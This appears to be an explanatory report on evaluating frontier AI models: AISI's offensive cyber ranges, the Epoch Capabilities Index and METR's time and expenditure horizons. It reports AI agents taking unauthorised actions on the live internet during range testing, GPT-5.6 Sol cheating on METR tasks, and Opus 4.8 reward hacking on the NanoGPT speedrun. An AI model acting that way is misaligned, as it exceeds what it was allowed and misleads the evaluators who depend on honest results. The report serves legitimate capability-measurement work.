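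The expert level still separated models that spring, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved only about half of those challenges. AISI also uses the suite to estimate time horizons like METR's, usually at 80% success, but it had too few long challenges. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from AISI, reports that the longest challenge takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt even with the limit, so AISI could not tell from the suite at what length the model's success would start to fall.

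AISI could still estimate horizons for these models, though with very wide upper margins, because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. This low limit makes models fail some challenges they could solve with more tokens. Without it, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. AISI accepts that its figures understate what models can do so that it can compare scores over time.

Harder challenges of the same kind would help only partly, because each tests a few skills in isolation. A real attack can require dozens of steps across several computers, and the attacker has to keep track of what it has learned along the way. AISI built its ranges to test models on this kind of extended attack.

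### How the step count works

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. A smaller range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

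A model usually makes ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with up to 100 million tokens. AISI records how many steps each attempt has completed at every point in the token budget, then averages these counts across the attempts.

If AISI recorded only finished attempts, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero, but counting steps distinguishes these models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives an average of 16 steps for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models. The average number of steps also depends less on luck than the number of finished attempts does. A model that finishes one attempt in ten on average has a 35% chance of finishing none in a set of ten.

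Once a model finishes some attempts, the step count shows how far the others got. In April, Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The three finished attempts made up 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. About four fifths of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three finished attempts.

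Some steps, however, are much harder than others, and because the steps form a chain, one hard step can keep a model from reaching later ones it could complete. The first version of Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

The reason for a stall can also be unclear. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI says such a model may lack the security skill for a particular step or may be unable to sustain such a long task. It also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short challenges for comparing models, because it has only a few ranges.

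### Results by model

The table shows the published results for The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Reported | Average steps (of 32) | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | not stated | 6 of 10 |
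| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the same spring it reached the limits of METR's software tasks. The newer version was also the first to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

By itself, the rise from three finished attempts to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that its estimate of what the best models can do may change with a later version of the same model, even without a new release.

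The result for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In that assessment, the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Four closed models had finished the range by then, and the best two had done so in six and seven of ten attempts.

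Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview both completed all 32 steps in their best attempts. But Kimi K3's other nine attempts averaged only about 15 steps, and its overall average was close to that of Opus 4.6, which never completed all 32. The best attempt shows that the model can complete a full attack, while the average better reflects how it usually performs.

By July, The Last Ones was itself close to saturation for the strongest models. A model that completes an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps can gain only 3.5 more. The range was still useful for measuring how far behind open-weight models were.

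### How the token budget changes the result

Extra tokens can add completed steps to an attempt but can't remove any, so the step count at the token limit is a lower bound on what the model would achieve with a larger budget. If the average step count is still rising at the limit, a larger budget would probably raise it further.

No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. At the 2.5-million-token limit AISI uses for its time horizons, every model would have appeared unable to complete the attack.

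The short challenges show the same effect. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of challenges only after AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady improvement requires exponentially more tokens.

Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first and shortens the measured time horizon. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the best models' 80% horizon rose from about two hours to 14. The longer estimate is less certain because it exceeds the length of the longest challenge, which is 12 hours. The time a person needs for a task is also only a rough guide to the tokens a model needs. Mythos Preview, for example, solved all six of the longest challenges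 within 2.5 million tokens.

The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. However, when AISI matched open-weight models with closed models of similar ability, it found the same matches at both limits.

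McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined whether scores had stopped rising at the largest token budgets. On the short challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high score that was still short of the maximum.

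These findings for The Last Ones rest on five attempts per model. McFadyen and colleagues counted a score as still rising if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it grew at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With five attempts of 32 steps each, one extra step in one attempt meets this threshold. Even a score that has levelled off may understate a model's ability, because the model might get further with a better harness.

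Evaluators can afford larger token budgets for a single test. In AISI's March 2026 experiment, an attempt at a short challenge with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of the 96 challenges would cost about $4,800 per model. A 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. An attacker could pay for many such attempts, which is a reason not to judge risk from tests with small budgets.

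### What finishing a range does not show

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real network. It has no security staff trying to stop the attack and no defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI also gives the model access to the network at the start and builds in a route to the goal. For closed models, AISI and CAISI switch off safeguards that could make the model refuse, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the model.

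AISI therefore concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. An attack that takes hours and triggers alerts throughout might complete all 32 steps on the range, even though a real security team could stop it at the second step.

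### The harder ranges that followed

AISI warned in April 2026 that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

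Zero Energy thus went from unsolved to saturated within a few model releases. A range without a planned route has no fixed chain of steps to count, so partial credit is harder to define. The success rate also can't show which Astra model is better. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra still differ in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least half its successes into failures.

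Zero Energy is more realistic than The Last Ones, but it leaves out important defences. Its security software ran automatically, and no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had to turn off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own.

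A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether they could have got in from outside.

Ranges have also become harder to build and run in other ways. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs while AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one. AISI responded with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and extra checks that a task can be solved as intended. It ran Zero Energy without internet access.

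AISI plans to better isolate the parts of Zero Energy's network and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. It could then measure how well a model gains access separately from what the model does afterwards.

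## Combining many benchmarks into one scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR and AISI respond to stronger models by building harder tasks, which later models solve. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to stay useful for longer by combining scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, so that new benchmarks can take over as old ones saturate.

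Ho, Denain and colleagues introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They used only existing scores, collecting 1,324 for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Google DeepMind funded the paper and employs two of its five authors, but Epoch AI owns the index. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

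### How the fit works

Ho and colleagues assume that three numbers determine the score of model m on benchmark b:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and a_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability, so the benchmark saturates quickly.

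METR's time horizon uses the same S-shaped curve but bases a task's difficulty on human completion times, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores. A benchmark is difficult if capable models do badly on it, and a model is capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks. Because each estimate depends on the other, a program estimates everything at once. It starts with all capabilities and difficulties at zero and all slopes at one, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values.

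The scores don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding five to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an early test of common-sense reasoning, to zero and its slope to one. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the paper's scale is about 24 index points.

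### An example with two benchmarks and three models

Suppose model A has been tested only on an old benchmark, model C only on a new one, and model B on both. Each benchmark has a slope of one, and the old one has a difficulty of zero.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | not run (prediction: 10%) | 1.1 |
| B | 90% | 25% | 2.2 |
| C | not run (prediction: 99%) | 75% | 4.4 |

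Solving the formula for capability gives

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

A's 75% on the old benchmark gives a capability of ln 3, or 1.1, and B's 90% gives ln 9, or 2.2. B scores only 25% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 1.1 above B's capability, at 3.3. C scores 75% on it, so C's capability is 1.1 above that difficulty, at 4.4.

The scores of A and C can now be compared, although the two share no benchmark. The new benchmark also shows that C is twice as far above B as B is above A. On the old benchmark, C would have scored only nine percentage points above B, while B scored 15 points above A.

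The estimate of C's capability is weak because it depends on the new benchmark's slope, which can't be determined from a single shared model. If the slope were two instead of one, C's capability would be 3.3, and its lead over B would be half as large. Running A on the new benchmark would help, because A should score about 10% if the slope is one and about 4% if it is two. A new benchmark can therefore take over from older ones reliably only if several models of different strength have been run on both. This resembles linking two versions of a task suite through shared tasks, except that the link here is shared models.

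Benchmarks are hardest to place on the scale when they first appear, because most models score near zero, where the curve is nearly flat. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

### Estimating a model from incomplete scores

Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores to give a model an index value, so the index depends much less on any one test than a time horizon does. Three models that had no time horizon in METR's log have values in Epoch AI's table: Claude Opus 4.7 (155.9), GPT-5.5 (158.7) and Grok 4.3 (149.2, for a beta version). GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR could not measure robustly because the model cheated, has a value of 161.1, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4.

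The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't account for cheating on the benchmarks. If a model raises its scores by finding the answers, the gain counts as capability in the fit.

An estimate from few scores can also be very uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a value of 143.8, but its interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8, so it could be weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet or stronger than GPT-5.4. Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The method produces many plausible sets of values for all the models together. The share of sets in which one model is ahead of another gives the probability that it is stronger, which is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap.

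Missing scores cause bias if companies publish only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem and tries to reduce it by running benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, both of which include bad results as well as good ones.

### Why scores near 100% say little

In the formula, each extra percentage point requires more capability as the score approaches 100%. Moving from 50% to 51% raises ln(score / (1 − score)) by 0.04. Moving from 97% to 98% raises it by 0.42, about ten times as much. On a 100-question benchmark, one wrongly marked answer could account for either difference.

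*A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, uses a simplified version of the model to express the problem in index points. A model that scored 50% on the private part of FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, would be placed at 161.6 ± 0.75, and one that scored 95% at 176 ± 4. On the curve these figures imply, going from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 index points, while going from 97% to 98% adds two. The post warns that its curves rest on very simplified assumptions.

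These large shifts occur when a nearly solved benchmark is the main evidence about a model. If the model also scores about 50% on a benchmark with the same slope, that second score almost entirely determines the least-squares estimate. A one-point error on the nearly solved benchmark then moves the estimate only about a tenth as far as a one-point error on the other. The index can therefore include saturated benchmarks without much harm, but it still needs a supply of harder ones so that each new model is also tested on some it has not nearly solved.

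### Results for 2026 and the pace of progress

Epoch AI's table gives these values for some of the strongest models from December 2025 to July 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
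| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 overlap almost entirely, so their order in the table means little. These intervals are also about twice as wide as those for models close to GPT-5, probably partly because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150, so uncertainty about the scale grows with distance from that score. Fewer benchmarks also remain difficult for the strongest models.

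Because Epoch AI fits all the values together, a model's value can change without any new tests of that model. In June, the news site ProPakistani reported values of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Both values are more than a point higher in the table above. A new record by one point is therefore weak evidence that the best model has changed.

Since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, the best index value has risen by 14 points a year. For models without this training, the rate is six points a year. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Growth of 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5 would have reached about 168 by then, so the new model was roughly five months ahead.

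The index can also show how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which METR's log could not in mid-2026. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. The true gap may be larger, because some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks.

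Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the pace of progress by fitting two straight lines that meet at the most likely turning point. They found that growth nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, in simulated data without any acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* provides some support for the change, finding a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

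### Companies' internal versions

Epoch AI publishes its code, so a company can calculate its own index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic combines public benchmarks with internal ones. According to the accompanying page on Epoch AI, Anthropic's index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own.

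Internal benchmarks let Anthropic score models before release, and their questions are less likely to leak into other companies' training data. But outsiders can't check the questions or the scoring, and few outside models have been tested on these benchmarks. Only a small number of scores therefore connect the public and internal parts of the table, and Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic also seems to choose different benchmarks for different purposes, since it used only 11 to compare Claude Opus 4.7 with Mythos Preview.

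A company's index can still show whether the company's progress has sped up or slowed down. If two versions of a scale differ only in their zero and unit, the ratio between two growth rates is the same on both. METR's November finding that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before is such a ratio. This comparison relies on the assumption that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

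### Is every point worth the same?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nothing in the data justifies that assumption. The spacing of the scale comes from the choice of one S-shaped curve for every benchmark. Suppose the best models score 130, 140 and 150 in three successive years, which looks like steady progress. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale so that these models score 130, 140 and 160, and redraw each benchmark's curve to match. The new scale would predict the same benchmark scores, but progress would appear to have doubled in speed. Unless the shape of the curves is fixed in advance, the benchmark scores establish only the order of the models.

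Epoch AI holds that a rise from 100 to 110 on the index should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It accepts that a score means nothing by itself and that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. It also maintains that changes in the slope of the trend indicate faster or slower progress, which Lewis disputes.

Lewis compares the index with METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 scores five points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the index, a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but its time horizon is more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this update would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress.

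Lewis concedes that the choice of curve alone makes little difference to the overall picture. Replacing the index values with the models' ranks produces a similar graph. Lewis is more concerned that people design new benchmarks around the models available at the time. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding them may have tilted the index towards those skills and produced some of the apparent acceleration. The newer benchmarks' slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, which is consistent with this explanation.

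Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checks the result on three other measures. Lewis reports that progress on METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index also sped up around 2024, while progress on WeirdML, a single benchmark, did not. Lewis suggests this is because the first two also mix older benchmarks with newer, steeper ones, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. The acceleration may well be real, but its size can't be determined from the index.

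### One number for uneven abilities

A single number can hide large differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable scores higher, at 167 to Astra's 164. A reader interested in automated AI research might care more about the software engineering scores.

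Ho and colleagues found similar differences between companies. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, while Gemini models did better on GeoBench. The single number still predicts most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation between models.

The assumption fails more clearly when the scale includes people as well as models. Most people score almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models do the opposite. The LessWrong post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore estimates four skills instead of one. This requires more data, because a fit with four skills would have to estimate about 900 numbers from the paper's 1,324 scores, compared with about 250 for a fit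 with one.

Epoch AI offers separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. To limit noise, it gives a model an index score in a field only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks. The strongest models could therefore lose their index score in a field once they had nearly solved its benchmarks.

### Training for the benchmarks

Companies can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this leads the index to overestimate some models. Using many benchmarks reduces this error. If a model scores near 50% on four benchmarks with the slope implied by the FrontierMath example, training that raises one score by ten percentage points raises the model's index value by only about half a point. If the other three benchmarks are nearly solved, the same gain raises the index value by about two points,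 which is almost two months of progress at the current rate.

The choice of benchmarks gives some benchmarks extra influence, even if nobody trains AI models for them. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and answers would stay the same. They suggest fitting the statistical model to results on individual questions instead, but many benchmarks publish only total scores.

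### Converting index points into time horizons

To give their scale a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both and tested it on the rest. The result, in minutes, was

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Most individual benchmarks were worse predictors, and SWE-bench Verified had no predictive value, even though METR's tasks also involve programming. The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two measures that rise steadily over time will correlate.

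In this formula, the horizon doubles with every 4.5 index points, close to Epoch AI's rough figure of five points for the time of the index's launch. The five-point rule works fairly well from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, where a five-point rise went with a horizon about 2.5 times as long. It is less reliable for single models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150 on the index, but their TH1.1 horizons were 214 and 320 minutes before METR's March correction.

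Starting from those two models, the rule gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 17 to 25 hours, much closer to METR's lowest estimate of 11.3 hours than to the 71 or 270 hours METR got by treating cheating differently. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rule gives about 100 to 150 hours. No task in TH1.1 takes people longer than 30 hours, so that suite can't be used to check that estimate.

Ho and colleagues went further beyond the data by extending the trend to October 2028 and converting the result into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even counting only 40 hours per week, the central estimate is more than 20 times the length of METR's longest task. Naam includes extrapolations from the index among the forecasts that greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

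## Building much longer tasks: METR's update of November 2026

When METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, it acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks, and it was already working on harder tests. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published results for TH2, a set of much longer tasks. The longest would take a person about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, compared with 30 hours for the longest in TH1.1.

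The extra length may not be enough for long. Going from 30 hours to 200 is 2.7 doublings, which would take about ten months at the pace METR now measures.

### The cost of timing people on very long tasks

Kinniment and colleagues formally timed people on only three TH2 tasks, all relatively easy to verify. They recruited experts at $200 to $350 an hour, so one attempt at a 200-hour task would cost $40,000 to $70,000. If half of the attempts failed, as in METR's first suite, each successful attempt would cost $80,000 to $140,000. Getting three successful attempts at a single task could cost more than $400,000.

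The time required is also a problem. Thirteen attempts at 200-hour tasks would take more total time than all of the roughly 800 attempts made for the first suite. Each would also need an expert who is free and willing to spend five weeks on a test.

Timing people on a task is even more expensive when their work is hard to check, because a completion time is useful only if the evaluator knows that the person succeeded. A program can check whether code runs faster, but judging a research plan takes another expert's time, and two experts may disagree. So the tasks with measured times are probably not typical of long research work.

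For the other tasks, METR has to rely on estimated lengths. If these are as rough as its estimates for older tasks, a task listed at 200 hours could easily take 50 hours or 800. People also have less experience estimating five-week tasks that nobody has timed.

As in TH1.1, the longest time estimates are probably too long, which would make recent models look better than they are. The tasks with measured times may have the opposite error, since experts who charge up to $350 an hour may well be faster than the contractors who did METR's shorter tasks. If so, the new tasks would look too short compared with the old ones, which is the bias ErnestScribbler warned about, and models would get too little credit for solving them.

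### A doubling time of 3.6 months

Across TH1.1 and TH2 together, Kinniment and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months (95% confidence interval: 2.1 to 4.9 months). That is tenfold growth a year, with a range of about fivefold to fiftyfold across the interval.

TH1.1 alone had given doubling times of 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. Both are inside the new interval, so the result is good evidence that horizons have kept growing quickly, but it can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed down.

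Even a moderate error in the estimated lengths of the long tasks would noticeably change the doubling time. If horizons appear to double 3.3 times in a year, but the new tasks are really half as long as METR thinks, actual growth would be 2.3 doublings, and the doubling time would be 5.1 months instead of 3.6. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots of how difficulty rises with human time, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks.

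If the trend continues, the 50% horizon will reach 200 hours, the length of the longest TH2 tasks, in July 2027. That projection puts the trend at about 44 hours in late November 2026. From that starting point, the ends of the confidence interval give dates of April and October 2027.

The suite would probably stop giving reliable measurements before then. TH1.1 became unreliable at just over half the length of its longest task. If the same were true of TH2, its limit would be about 107 hours, which the trend reaches around April 2027. More tasks near the upper end would delay this.

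### Tasks that need human judgement

Longer tasks still have the limits of automatic scoring. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, also works best on tasks where a computer can check success, so METR's suites focus on the kind of work that this training improves most.

METR's update also included tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR staff then scored. The staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

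METR's staff are well placed to judge this, since designing evaluations is their job. But the result doesn't show how far models are behind people, because many first proposals from human newcomers might fail too. It also can't rank the models, because a test on which every model scores zero separates them no better than a saturated suite does. And a zero doesn't rule out occasional success. For example, a model that produced a useful design 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 20 designs.

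In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task includes a human comparison, but the standard has to come from human judgement. If two qualified judges agree on 80% of arguments, a model that agrees with either of them 80% of the time is doing as well as a person. Higher agreement might only mean that the model has learned one judge's preferences.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Much of that work would be grading. If an expert needs an hour to assess each result, grading six runs of each of 20 tasks takes 120 hours, and the evaluator has to repeat this work with every model release.

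### Measuring progress in dollars

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure with no maximum score. It applies to problems on which people and AI agents can keep making improvements, such as making a program faster. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value on smaller budgets, and the human is better value on larger ones.

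METR had two reasons to look beyond time horizons. Pass-or-fail scoring discards information about how good a solution is. A time horizon also doesn't fully specify how much the model may spend on tokens and experiments, which matters when more spending keeps improving the result.

METR applied the measure to its test of GPT-5.5 and five other models on the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight specialized processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they reduced the time from about 45 minutes to less than two, setting 82 records. Checking an improvement takes little computing time because each training run is so short, although timings vary and each solution needs many runs.

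To find the human cost, METR asked two leading contributors how long they had spent on six of their records. Together, the six records took about 140 hours and improved the speed by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the human effort behind every record. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with reported times, so METR scaled the estimates up by 58%. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

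Each model had one attempt at improving a record from March 2026, at a cost of up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest. At the $3,300 point, it had achieved an improvement of about 1.3%, the same as expected from a human for that amount. Its final improvement was only about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work would be expected to bring 4%.

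This pattern of early gains followed by little progress is common. METR explains it by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. Agents can pick the low apples quickly but can't reach the high ones, so running an agent twice doesn't double the harvest. People are slower but can reach more of the tree.

The agent no longer saves any money at the expenditure horizon, so that is not the best point to stop using it. METR also describes a measure of cost saving. For example, an agent that achieved a 0.8% improvement for $500 would save $1,500 compared with human work. METR chose the expenditure horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate.

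### How firm are the dollar figures?

The results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Across the table, a tenfold difference in human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The first row also reverses the order of the two models. The $14,400 figure exceeds the runs' $10,000 limit, so it presumably assumes that spending more would not have improved the results further.

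METR thinks it probably underestimated how much time people spent, because it couldn't fully count earlier research or time spent thinking about ideas. One contributor estimated that this background work took about 500 hours over the year. That would add 28 hours to each of the contributor's 18 records, more than the 24 hours per record that METR counted. Elsewhere in the note, METR describes this time as several days, so the right correction is unclear.

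The comparison also includes computing costs for the agents but only labor for the humans. Computing for experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. Including it would probably change the human figure little. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for a combined 25 records, or less than $200 for each 1% if their other records brought similar gains. METR thinks its agent harness was wasteful, but that a cheaper one wouldn't change the expenditure horizon dramatically.

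The dollar amounts make the ranking of the models look more certain than it is. METR made one long run per model, and its error bands cover only noise in timing the solutions, not how much better or worse the same model might do on a second attempt.

Some of the improvements also had little practical use. The contest's maintainer considered about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's worth adopting. Counting only these parts would reduce the two horizons to at most about $2,250 and $1,250. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but rejected an optimization by Opus 4.8 that continued training only until the model reached the target. METR regards such brittle tricks as a kind of reward hacking. People therefore still need to review the runs, even when the score is continuous.

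### A measure that can still run out

People can always try to beat the latest record, so the expenditure horizon has no fixed upper limit. But its meaning can change as models improve. If one agent has already made the easy improvements, the next agent has fewer of them left to make and seems weaker. The record METR started from already included some improvements made by AI.

Starting from an older record instead risks contamination, because a model may have seen the later solutions in its training data. METR found this when it started from a much earlier record. Evaluators who compare models over several years therefore have to keep changing the starting point or the problem, and each change makes the scores harder to compare.

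The measure also assumes that agents run out of ideas sooner than people do, so their returns fall faster. If that stopped being true, the two curves might never cross, in which case the horizon would be undefined. METR would instead compare the cost of each further 1% improvement. It notes that if this happened throughout advanced AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

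METR estimates that people put about $250,000 of labor into the contest, or 76 times Opus 4.8's horizon. It concluded that agents working alone have so far had little effect on progress in this contest. The test doesn't measure what people achieve with an agent's help, which may be considerably more.

### How agents do at work inside AI companies

Data from inside AI companies offer another check on benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often its coding agents completed research tasks without help:

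| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
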